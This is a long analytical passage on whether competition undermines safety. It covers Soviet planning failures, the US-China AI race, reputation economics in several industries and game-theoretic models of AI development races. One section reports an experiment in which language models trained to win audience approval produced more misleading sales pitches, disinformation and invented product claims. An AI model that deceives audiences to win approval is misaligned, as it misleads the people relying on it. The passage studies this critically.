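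The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986 had less to do with rivalry. It killed about 30 workers and firefighters within a few months, and the World Health Organization estimated that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people might eventually die from the radiation. The operators were testing whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps. According to Zhores Medvedev's *The Legacy of Chernobyl* (1990), the plant's director had certified the reactor as complete on the last day of 1983, before it had passed this test, to meet the plant's plan for the year.

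Secrecy and complacency made the test far more dangerous. In 1983, engineers starting a similar reactor in Lithuania found that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the power instead of reducing it. The designers promised changes but did not make them in time, and Chernobyl's operating instructions did not mention the danger. After the explosion, the authorities waited about 36 hours before evacuating the nearby town of Pripyat. They announced the accident only after a Swedish power station detected the fallout.

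Environmental damage mostly followed from targets. To grow more cotton, planners diverted the rivers that fed the Aral Sea, once the world's fourth-largest lake. Philip Micklin reported in *Desiccation of the Aral Sea* (1988) that the sea's level fell by nearly 13 metres between 1960 and 1987 and its area shrank by 40 per cent. Whaling is an even clearer example. Yulia Ivashchenko and Phillip Clapham estimate in *Too Much Is Never Enough* (2014) that Soviet fleets killed about 534,000 whales in the twentieth century and concealed a third of them from the international commission that set quotas. Crews earned bonuses for exceeding their targets, and planners raised the next target after a good year.

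Some people would call this rivalry too, since managers and officials competed for promotion and resources. One defender of the general argument claims that even a communist world government would face the problem, because researchers would still compete for funds and prestige. That may be true, but a whaling captain with no competitors would still have had to meet his target. Like a firm that pursues only profit, the ministry rewarded one measurable result and neglected everything else. If every such failure counts as rivalry, the argument becomes as hard to disprove as the claim that everything a company does is for profit.

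A socialist can object that the Soviet Union armed itself because capitalist countries threatened it, so its weapons programmes do not show how a socialist world would behave. No one has observed such a world. But Soviet and Chinese troops fought over their border in 1969, when both countries were communist and had nuclear weapons, so countries without capitalists can evidently fear each other enough to arm.

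### An exchange about ownership

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum applied this history to AI. Replying to Garrison Lovely's January 2024 post about his Jacobin article, the reader argued that the pressure to advance AI quickly was not unique to capitalism. The reader cited Soviet nuclear and biological weapons, along with figures showing that the Soviet Union spent a larger share of its income on research and development in 1980 than the United States, Japan or West Germany did. The reader also argued that China's AI industry follows priorities set by the state, which wants security, control and economic growth and would want them even without markets.

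A second reader answered that AI progress depends mainly on accumulating computers, and that capitalism rewards people for accumulating things. A government could decide to spend 20 per cent of national income on computing, but its officials would gain little more from this than any other citizen. Private owners expect to keep the returns, so they invest without being told to. This reader mostly counted that in capitalism's favour, but noted that someone who thinks rapid progress is dangerous could conclude the opposite. The first reader then agreed that capitalism probably makes AI advance faster, but doubted that the difference was large enough to make the economic system a useful way to think about human survival.

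Lovely reported that the philosopher David Chalmers had also told him that socialist societies would feel strong pressure to build AGI. Lovely did not deny this but pointed out that the leading developers were all corporations. He argued that a firm that could replace labour with AI would greatly increase its profits, whereas a government has to weigh growth and military advantage against stability and popular support. He also thought governments were more likely to pay to reduce a risk to everyone, while firms were more likely to pass the cost on to others.

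The Soviet record weakens Lovely's answer. The government cared about stability and its own reputation, but it often protected them by hiding dangers. It could also invest enormous sums when it felt threatened. American intelligence estimates put Soviet military spending in the 1980s at roughly 15 to 17 per cent of national income. That is not far below the 20 per cent that the second reader thought officials would have little reason to spend on computing. That reader's point holds best in peacetime, because private owners will invest heavily in a promising technology even without a foreign enemy, and a planned economy may not.

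### The United States and China

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, describe overlapping races among states, firms and researchers. Their examples include a July 2025 White House plan that stressed national leadership in AI, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin urging staff to work 60 hours a week to win the AGI race. For simplicity, their formal model has two countries as its only players and assumes that governments guide what companies do. The model can help diplomats think through a bargain, but it does not establish who is driving the race.

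Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2025) put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Together the contracts are worth at most about a tenth of 1 per cent of the $700 billion that one estimate forecast for the AI industry's capital spending in 2026. American companies are therefore spending mostly investors' and customers' money in the hope of profit. Schneier and Sanders likewise describe the constant pursuit of slightly better models as a decision companies make under market incentives, not one the technology requires.

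The state plays a larger part in China. A 2017 plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Martin Beraja and colleagues estimate that government venture funds invested $184 billion in Chinese AI firms between 2000 and 2023, so private investment figures understate China's effort. But the state's aims differ from those of American laboratories. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 focused on spreading AI through industry and public services, and Lovely had earlier noted claims that the Communist Party cared more about uses such as facial recognition than about AGI. DeepSeek, whose founder does want to build AGI, grew out of a private hedge fund.

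Policy on computer chips mixes commercial and strategic motives. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release set off the commercial rush, so strategic rivalry did not begin as an excuse for that rush. In April 2025 it also blocked Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. By August it had agreed to allow sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, and in December it announced that it would permit the more powerful H200 for 25 per cent. A government that cared only about winning a strategic race would hardly have made those deals. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, even though the chip would have helped those companies commercially, because they wanted China to rely on its own chips.

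If China abandoned advanced AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still compete for the same customers and investors, as they did when Google rushed out its Bard chatbot in response to Microsoft. If a single company controlled all American development, Washington would still worry about falling behind China. Judging by who pays for it, commerce explains most of the American race's speed. Strategic rivalry matters more to whether anyone can stop the race, since a government that could order its own companies to slow down may refuse while a foreign rival continues. The general argument is right about the obstacle posed by strategic rivalry, but it understates the one posed by commerce.

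### Can good values compete?

Joe Carlsmith (2025), a philosopher who writes about the future of AI, extended Alexander's worry to the very long term, well beyond the next hundred years, in *Can Goodness Compete?*, a public talk in San Francisco. Power wins competitions, and power is not the same as goodness, so those who trade goodness for power seem to gain an advantage each time they do so. He compared consciousness to holidays at a very demanding job. An employer may allow only as much holiday as keeps staff productive, and under sufficiently fierce competition, consciousness, pleasure, beauty and concern for the weak might likewise survive only while they were useful.

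Carlsmith separates several versions of this problem because some are easier to solve than others. People with good values may lose because they start with fewer resources or make mistakes. They could avoid some losses by copying what works for their rivals, such as saving instead of spending, and using the proceeds for good purposes later. He considers the problem hardest when good values are themselves a disadvantage. His example is a "locust-like" value system, whose holders care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. A group that cares about other people can't copy every locust strategy, since some require mistreating people.

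A small disadvantage becomes large over time. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. The locusts' wealth grows by 3 per cent a year, while the other group's grows by 2 per cent because it spends some of it on leisure and caring for the weak. After a century the kinder group owns about 27 per cent of the total, and after 500 years less than 1 per cent. These figures assume that growth never runs into limits and that neither group changes. If all the available resources eventually have owners who can defend them, faster growth stops being an advantage.

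How much a group suffers by losing also depends on whether the law protects its property. In this example, the kinder group becomes about seven times richer over the first century even as its share falls, and with that protection it can go on living as it likes. In a war, the locusts could take what it has. The same competitive pressure may therefore lead to very different outcomes with and without law, which Alexander's general pattern obscures. But a group that owns nearly everything may be able to change the law and remove that protection.

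## The argument that markets reward safety, tested in other industries

Scott Alexander's coffee planter, however ruthless, has to grow coffee that people will drink. Defenders of markets build on this point to argue that a dangerous product is a bad product, so competition punishes firms that neglect safety.

Buyers pay more for goods they trust, and business customers pay especially well because a breakdown can stop their own work. A firm known for reliability risks losing future sales if it cheats. Even when buyers are careless, insurers charge more to a firm with a bad record, courts make it compensate its victims, and rivals publicise its failures. This is a serious reply to Karl Marx, because the competition that can force a kind owner to adopt harsh methods can also force a ruthless owner to adopt safe ones. On this view, more competition should mean more safety, since a monopolist's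 customers have nowhere else to go.

### The price of honesty

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when a firm's reputation is enough to keep it honest. They assumed that no court enforces promises, that managers place no value on honesty, and that buyers cannot judge quality before they buy. But they also assumed that if a firm cheats one customer, every customer finds out by the next round of purchases and stops trusting it. Under these assumptions, a firm stays honest if its one-time gain from cheating is less than the present value of its future premiums, the amounts by which its price exceeds the cost of making the product properly.

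Suppose a firm sells 1,000 cycle helmets a year. A sound helmet costs $40 to make, and a flimsy one that looks identical costs $30, so cheating for a year saves $10,000. If competition has pushed the price down to $40, the firm has no premium to lose, so it cheats. If the price is $41, honesty brings in an extra $1,000 a year. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, $1,000 a year for ever is worth $20,000, and the firm won't give that up for $10,000. In general, honesty pays when *m*/*r* is greater than *s*, where *m* is the premium on each helmet, *r* is the interest rate and *s* is the saving from making the helmet badly. Here the firm needs a premium of more than 50 cents a helmet.

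The example keeps sales constant, but Klein and Leffler also considered a cheat who expands production to sell more at the high price. They found that a large enough premium still deters cheating under most conditions. At 5 per cent interest, it fails only if the cheat would increase output by more than 20 times an honest firm's output.

Klein and Leffler conclude that when the price just covers the cost of good quality, "firms will always cheat consumers". This counts against the view that more competition always makes products safer. Buyers foresee the cheating and will pay only what a flimsy helmet is worth, so no firm makes a sound one. Adam Smith thought his natural price served customers well, but it is too low to sustain good quality if they cannot judge the quality of what they are buying. Klein and Leffler point out that Smith himself had noticed the remedy, which is to pay more.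 He observed that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than equally skilled workers because customers trusted them with precious materials.

Klein and Leffler argue that firms compete for the premium by spending money on things that are worthless without a good name, such as advertising. If it costs $20,000 to establish a helmet brand, a premium of $1,000 a year is only an ordinary 5 per cent return, so new firms aren't tempted to enter the trade and compete the premium away. A firm that cheats still loses the $20,000 it spent.

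### When reputation fails

The 50-cent premium depends on buyers finding out within a year. If they took ten years, the firm would save $10 on every helmet it sold in that time, and the premium would have to be more than $6.29 to keep it honest. If they took twenty years, the premium would have to be more than $16.53.

Rare accidents cause a similar problem. Suppose buyers learn about the flimsy helmets only through a notorious accident, and the chance of one each year is *q*. Honesty is then profitable only if the premium is greater than *rs*/*q*. When *q* is 1 per cent, the premium must exceed $50, which would more than double the price of the helmet. The penalty is also limited, because a firm can lose its future premiums only once, whether the accident injures one person or a thousand.

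Reputation does little to protect people who aren't customers. A buyer has a selfish reason to pay for a helmet that protects his head, but not for brakes that protect a pedestrian. If customers gain from harm to others, a firm may profit from a reputation for causing it.

### Emissions tests in New York

Car owners in New York State must have their cars' emissions tested, mostly at private garages. The state fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages cannot compete by charging less. Most owners want a pass, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in which garage an owner chooses.

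*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. It counted each facility's rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. Each additional rival was associated with a rise of 0.07 percentage points in the pass rate, or 0.09 after adjusting for the neighbourhood and the car's model, age and mileage. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so even the smaller figure means that, with one more rival nearby, about one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead. The effect was strongest for the first rival and faded after about the sixth.

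Cars in crowded neighbourhoods might have been cleaner, so Bennett and colleagues looked at cases in which competition should not matter. Police departments, universities and utilities ran 442 facilities that tested only their own vehicles, and these did not pass more cars when other garages were close by. The researchers also compared older cars with newer ones, which were harder to pass fraudulently. A mechanic can hide a fault by wiping the car's computer, but this resets the computer's self-checks, and the test rejects a car with too many unfinished checks. The rules allowed two unfinished checks on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 and only one on newer cars. Extra rivals raised the pass rate of the older cars but had almost no effect on the newer ones. Owners of luxury cars, who seldom switched garages, got no extra leniency from garages with more rivals.

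Garages had good reason to please their customers. An owner whose car failed was 11 per cent less likely to come back the following year, and a 2006 Jeep could need more than $2,200 of servicing and repairs annually. New garages, which had few regular customers and often closed within two years, responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established ones. Klein and Leffler's mechanism works against the public here, because a garage protects its future income by giving customers the false result they want.

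Competition explains only part of the cheating, however. Earlier studies of an older tailpipe test, in California, Mexico and New York, estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed. The effect of each extra rival, one car in a hundred, is small by comparison. Even a garage with no rival nearby sells repairs, and so has a reason to please its customers. The fixed price may also have made the cheating worse, because garages that could not attract customers with a discount had to offer them something else.

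### Hospitals in England

English hospitals allow a closer comparison, because the government changed how they competed while they kept treating the same diseases. They belonged to the publicly owned National Health Service (NHS), so private shareholders played no part in any effect competition had on them.

From 1991, hospitals competed for contracts from local health authorities, which negotiated over price but had very little information about quality. The government promoted competition until 1995, then played it down, and discouraged it after 1997. In *Competition and Quality*, Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008) used these changes to estimate how competition affected deaths from heart attacks. They measured competition by counting the hospitals within 30 minutes' drive, and found that it was associated with more deaths but shorter waiting times. They concluded that hospitals had cut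 back on care that the authorities could not measure in order to reduce waiting times, which the authorities could measure.

In 2006 a different kind of competition began. Patients who needed planned treatment could now choose from several hospitals, and the government paid a fixed price for each treatment, so hospitals had to attract patients with something other than a discount. The government also started to publish information about quality, including death rates.

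Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2010), in *Death by Market Power*, compared 162 hospitals before and after the reform. Hospitals with more competitors had higher death rates from heart attacks before the reform and lower ones afterwards. They estimated that a 10 per cent fall in the concentration of a hospital's market, measured by a standard index of market shares, reduced heart attack deaths by 2.46 per cent, or about a third of a percentage point on an average death rate of 13.2 per cent. Hospitals facing more competition also sent patients home sooner without spending more. The researchers found no effect when they ran the same comparison between 2001 and 2003, before the reform, which makes it less likely that the improvement continued an older trend.

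Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues (2011), in *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?*, reached a similar conclusion from the records of individual patients. After the reform, the death rate fell about 0.31 percentage points a year faster where competition was one standard deviation stronger. The average death rate over the whole study period was 13.82 per cent.

Both teams used heart attack deaths as a measure, even though people having heart attacks don't choose between hospitals. They did so because hospitals can't easily manipulate the figure, and they assumed that a hospital which improved its management to attract patients for planned operations would also treat emergencies better. Most patients have a given operation only once, so they can't punish a bad hospital by refusing to return. But Cooper and colleagues point out that family doctors refer many patients for the same treatment and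 see how they recover. The doctor can act as the repeat customer in Klein and Leffler's argument.

Later work makes the benefit look less certain. In *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality* (2018), Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues followed emergency patients from 2002 to 2010 and adjusted for more detailed diagnoses. They found no statistically significant effect of the reform on deaths among about 288,000 heart attack patients or 214,000 stroke patients. Among 91,000 hip fracture patients, the reform reduced the death rate by 0.62 percentage points, from an average of 3.5 per cent, but the plausible range was 0.01 to 1.22 points.

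Competition at fixed prices can even lower quality. Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2021), in *Hospital competition and quality for non‐emergency patients in the English NHS*, found that hospitals with more rivals gave worse care and had longer waits for planned hip and knee replacements. They thought this was probably because hospitals lost money on these operations at the fixed prices, and so had little reason to attract more patients. Cooper and colleagues discuss research in California that linked competition for patients on Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, to more deaths. The researchers suspected that Medicare paid too little for treating heart attacks.

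The English evidence is therefore stronger against price competition when quality is hidden than in favour of competition at fixed prices. It is also consistent with Klein and Leffler's argument that the fear of losing a customer can improve a seller's behaviour only if the seller profits from that customer.

### Airlines after deregulation

The reputation argument ought to apply well to air travel. Crashes make headlines, passengers care intensely about them, and the airline loses an expensive aircraft as well as its good name. In 1978 the US Congress ended federal control of fares and routes, and critics feared that airlines competing on price would spend less on maintenance and training. Nancy Rose reviewed the evidence in *Fear of Flying?* (1992) and found that accident rates had continued to fall.

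But Congress had deregulated prices, not safety. The Federal Aviation Administration still certified aircraft, licensed pilots and inspected maintenance, so no airline could legally undercut another by abandoning those standards. Safety can therefore improve during fierce price competition when a regulator is in place. We can't infer from this case how safe airlines would have been without a regulator, and better aircraft and navigation would probably have reduced accidents in any case.

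Investors do punish airlines for crashes, though not heavily. Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman, in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (1988), found that a serious accident reduced the value of an airline's shares by about 1 per cent on average, far less than the accident cost society. Passengers hardly avoided the airline before deregulation, and there was only weak evidence that they did after it. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney, in *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (1989), found that shares fell when the airline was to blame for a crash but not when it wasn't, and that higher insurance premiums accounted for some of the loss. Investors can evidently distinguish bad management from bad luck, but a loss of 1 per cent would not by itself persuade a profit-seeking board to spend much on preventing a rare crash.

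In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Rose also found that lower profits went with more accidents at 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986, particularly the smaller ones. A struggling airline may lack the money for safety, or it may expect so little future profit that its reputation no longer matters much. Leonard Horner likewise thought that bad trade tempted mill owners to break the Factory Acts. Competition that makes airlines more efficient may therefore be safe as long as it does not bring them close to bankruptcy.

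### Credit ratings

Rating agencies grade the risk that a borrower will fail to repay its debts. Investors rely on the grades, but the borrower usually pays for them and wants high ones, which make borrowing cheaper. An agency therefore resembles a New York garage, except that it has a reputation for accuracy to protect, because its grades are worth paying for only while investors believe them.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated credit rating for decades until Fitch became a serious competitor. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), compared American industries in which Fitch had won different shares of the ratings business between 1995 and 2006. Where Fitch's share grew, Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting which borrowers would default. Bennett and colleagues regard this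 as similar to the garages' leniency, though legal, and say it harmed society by giving investors less accurate information.

New competitors have also raised standards. For many years a single agency, A.M. Best, rated American insurance companies. Neil Doherty, Anastasia Kartasheva and Richard Phillips, in *Information Effect of Entry into Credit Ratings Market* (2012), found that when Standard & Poor's entered this market, it set a higher standard than Best for a similar grade. Stronger insurers paid for the second rating because it distinguished them from weaker companies with the same Best rating. Han Xia (2014) found that Standard & Poor's ratings of a company became more accurate after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began to rate that company.

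So the number of rivals doesn't determine whether ratings become stricter or more lenient. Fitch competed for borrowers who mostly wanted a high grade. Standard & Poor's attracted insurers who wanted a grade that weaker companies could not get, and Egan-Jones's customers would lose money if its ratings were wrong.

### Experiments on markets and morals

These industry studies show how firms respond to incentives. *Morals and Markets* (2013), by Armin Falk and Nora Szech, tested whether markets also make people care less about harming others. The experiment used laboratory mice that were no longer needed and would otherwise have been killed. Some participants decided alone whether to take 10 euros and let a mouse die or refuse the money and save it, and 46 per cent took the money. Other participants bargained in pairs over how to divide 20 euros. The seller had charge of a mouse, which died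 if the pair reached a deal, and 72 per cent of sellers were willing to let it die for 10 euros or less. In a larger market with several buyers and sellers, 76 per cent were.

The difference is large, but trading may not have caused it. Sellers bargained over several rounds, while people who decided alone made only one decision. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2023), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir attributed the decline in moral behaviour to repetition, not to the market.

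Because results depend so much on an experiment's design, Huber, Dreber and colleagues asked many research teams to design their own for *Competition and moral behavior* (2023). Each team had to compare a competitive condition with a control, using real money and no deception, but could choose how to create competition and measure morality. Ninety-five teams submitted designs. The organisers randomly picked 50, of which 45 were ready in time, and randomly assigned 18,123 online participants to those 45.

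On average, competition made behaviour worse by 0.085 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each condition, the one who had faced competition would have behaved worse only about 52 times in 100. The results also varied far more between designs than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimated that the true effect had a standard deviation of 0.17 to 0.19 across designs, about twice the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs in ten. The half of the designs that other teams had rated more highly showed no clear effect.

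The meta-analysis gives little support to the idea that competition generally corrupts people, and it is a reason not to rely on any single experiment, including the one with mice. But it provides little evidence about Marx's coercive laws of competition, which can operate without changing anyone's morals. A participant who behaves decently in an online experiment loses only a small payment, while a business owner who does so under those laws can lose the business.

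### Language models that compete for approval

Software can also become more deceptive when people select it for success. *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou's experiment on sales, elections and social media, used two small language models, Qwen and Llama. A model wrote two messages about each of 1,024 real products, political candidates or news stories. Another language model played an audience of 20 people, and the message that most of them preferred won. El and Zou then trained the first model to write more like the winning messages. In one version of the training, it also learned to predict the audience's comments.

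They tested the trained models on 1,024 new items and used another language model to detect deceptive or harmful messages. The table shows the percentage of messages it flagged before and after the version of the training that included comments.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
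| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

The models' behaviour got worse in nine of the ten comparisons, even though El and Zou had told them to stay truthful, but the size of the change varied greatly. The best-known figure for sales, a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, is Llama's increase from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent, or about three more misleading pitches in 1,024. When El and Zou repeated the check on the untrained model, its score ranged from 1.76 to 2.54 per cent, so an increase of that size could easily be noise. The 188.6 per cent rise in social media disinformation is more reliable, since it represents an increase from about 17 of Qwen's posts to 49 and repeated checks gave almost the same figures. But Llama's disinformation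 on the same task fell by more than a quarter.

The summary figures also make the trade-off look neater than it was. The 6.3 per cent gain in sales and the 14 per cent rise in deception came from different versions of the training. For elections, the gain in votes came from Llama and the increase in disinformation from Qwen. El and Zou also used a second simulated audience, in which people were described by age, income and education instead of by a short biography. Misrepresentation and populism increased again, but on average election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

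Real people responded much as the simulated audience had, preferring the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 56 per cent of 925 comparisons. Yet the experiment left out the safeguard that Klein and Leffler relied on, because the simulated customers never received the product or decided whether to buy from the same seller again. They also saw only the pitches, so they could not check claims such as one pitch's promise that a watch case was made of soft silicone, which the product description did not mention. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented facts. The results therefore apply best to audiences that cannot check what a model tells them, as in much advertising and politics, rather than to careful customers in a long relationship with a supplier.

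### What decides the direction

Competitors improve what their customers can see and care about, if those customers are worth keeping. The English hospitals are the best evidence that it matters what buyers can see, although the government fixed prices at about the same time as it improved the information buyers had.

Better information helps only if buyers want what the public wants. Publishing quality data helps patients avoid bad hospitals, but if New York published every garage's emissions-test pass rate, owners of dirty cars could use it to find a dishonest mechanic. Similarly, a borrower looking for a generous credit rating benefits from knowing which agency is most generous.

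By this test, competition should make AI products more reliable in many ordinary uses. A company that buys an AI model to write software can soon tell whether the programs work, and it can switch suppliers if they don't. It has much more trouble telling whether the same model would help a stranger make a biological weapon, and it would bear only a tiny part of the harm. Some customers may even prefer a model with fewer safeguards because it refuses fewer of their requests. A developer that spends heavily on preventing such a catastrophe has little to show its customers, since they can't tell a disaster it prevented from one that was never going to happen.

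## What economic models of technology races show

An AI developer must decide how much to spend on safety while its rivals press ahead, even though it cannot show customers the disasters it has prevented. Because the race to AGI is still under way and nobody can study how it ended, economists use models, as they have for patent races since the 1970s. A model cannot settle how dangerous AI is, but it can show which conclusions follow from which assumptions. Some models support and others contradict two claims that many people think obvious: that more competitors mean more danger, and that a worse danger makes competitors more careful.

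### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

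Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with no enmity doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/μ, and each victory it takes from a rival is worth *se*. But it also adds *ε* to the chance of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. These effects balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that figure is above 1,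 the teams choose complete safety. Teams are therefore less careful when they have more rivals or hate them more, and more careful when ability matters more, because cutting corners then wins fewer races.

The table applies the formulas to a case in which μ is 2 and enmity is 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
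| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams mean more danger in every row, but this can reverse when teams know only their own capability. Weak teams then cut safety to compensate, while a strong team expects to win without doing so. With more teams, a weak one is less likely to win. If μ is 5 and enmity is one half, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five.

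### What rivals know about each other

The table also shows that knowledge of the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous, the result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues most. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team takes as many safety precautions as it can without giving the second team a reason to cut its own and overtake it. If the two are close, it takes very few. This seems to count against openness between AI companies.

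Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, found that the result depends on an extreme assumption. In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery and colleagues added luck, so that a small lead only improves the odds of winning. In their model, publishing capabilities may lead rivals who learn that they are close to cut safety to get ahead, but it gives those who learn that they are far apart less reason to compete. The first effect dominates if small leads are decisive. In a more uncertain race, which they think is more realistic, public knowledge of capabilities is often safer than secrecy.

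They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as the safety of the losers' systems matters more, because losers tend to be the weaker teams that cut corners to catch up. Each team also relies more on the others' precautions, as countries do when they share the job of cutting carbon emissions.

Openness has a further advantage if firms can react to one another over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger begins when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. In one equilibrium, firms that are level pause together if they are not too far past that point, but race if they are well beyond it. Hidden capabilities make such a pause harder to sustain, according to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier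 AI* (2026). A firm that can't see its rival's progress can't tell whether the rival has stopped. In the 2013 model, the teams choose only once, so they have no pause to monitor and can use what they know only to judge how much safety to give up.

### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

A simpler model, invented here as an illustration, shows why firms might keep racing even when they expect racing to leave them worse off. Each of *n* firms divides its effort between speed and safety, and *x* is the share it puts into speed. A firm's chance of winning is its *x* divided by the sum of every firm's *x*. The winner causes a disaster with probability equal to its own *x*. If there is no disaster, the winner gains 1 and the others get nothing. If there is a disaster, every firm loses *D*.

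By going slightly faster, a firm gains a better chance of the prize but makes a disaster more likely if it wins. When all the firms have balanced these effects, each chooses

*x* = (*n* − 1) / (*n* − 1 + *n*(1 + *D*))

The next table shows the results when a disaster costs each firm as much as the prize is worth (*D* = 1). In the last column, one firm puts no effort into speed while the others carry on as before.

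| Firms | Effort on speed, and chance of disaster | Expected payoff of each firm | Expected payoff of a firm that stops racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Three | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Five | 0.29 | −0.14 | −0.29 |

With five firms, each expects to lose 0.14 and would be better off if nobody had started. But a firm that stops expects to lose twice as much, because the others can still cause a disaster. If all five agreed to put almost nothing into speed, each would expect to gain nearly 0.20.

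Much of the danger appears as soon as there is a second firm. A firm with no rivals would win at any speed, so it would put almost everything into safety. With two firms, the chance of disaster is 20 per cent, and adding more firms never raises it above 33 per cent. Merging five firms into two would remove less than a third of the danger.

A worse disaster makes these firms more careful, but they still expect to lose more. If *D* rises from 1 to 10, five firms reduce their effort on speed from 0.29 to 0.07, yet each firm's expected loss rises from 0.14 to 0.49. The expected payoff reaches zero when there are 2 + 1/*D* firms, so if the disaster is very severe, adding a third firm is enough to make every firm expect a loss.

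*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more bleakly, that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on whether rivals deploy AGI. Each player suffers the harm whichever of them deploys, so it cancels out when a player compares deploying with waiting. A larger catastrophe only widens the range of conditions in which rational players deploy at an expected loss. A firm in the illustration has some reason to care how bad a disaster would be because it can make its own system safer, but a player who believes that somebody will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway has no such reason.

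### The effects of money, mergers and promises

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that firms may race at an expected loss (see the first section), develop a fuller model in which each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety delays AGI but makes disaster less likely. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

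In the model, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI if the number of firms is below a critical level, and to lose if it is above. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on its safety reverses at that critical number. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, explains that in a market with few firms, extra resources may improve safety because developers can put more into safety while also progressing faster. A government that restricted computing power in such a market would therefore delay AGI but could make it more dangerous.

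Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists, concludes that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. Adam Smith would have distrusted this advice, because established firms would want fewer competitors and government support whether or not these made anyone safer. The model assumes that the remaining firms divide the extra resources as its equations predict, and it doesn't account for a firm that takes the money and lobbies against safety rules.

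It can also help if one firm convincingly commits to slower and safer development. Its rivals should slow down in response, and all the firms may gain. In the two-firm illustration above, suppose firm A commits to a speed of 0.10, half the usual level. Firm B's best reply is to slow from 0.20 to about 0.15, since it has less to fear from being overtaken. The chance of disaster falls from 20 to 13 per cent. A's expected payoff rises slightly, from 0.20 to 0.22, and B's rises to 0.38. This works only if A can't go back on its commitment. Once B has slowed to 0.15, A would do best by speeding up again to 0.18, and if B foresees this, it won't slow down.

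Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public developer can also help in some conditions. The Harris School describes a government project that would offer a safer path to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful. Such a project would need a serious chance of winning to make much difference. If a public laboratory with a speed of 0.10 joined the five firms in the illustration, it would win only about 7 per cent of the time, and the chance of disaster would fall by little more than one percentage point.

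The model may also explain why AI executives ask for regulation while investing billions in development. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School that companies may want common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep pace. The Staffordshire potters who petitioned Parliament in 1863 gave much the same reason. Executives can therefore ask for regulation without being hypocritical or especially public-spirited.

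### Releasing too early, or too late

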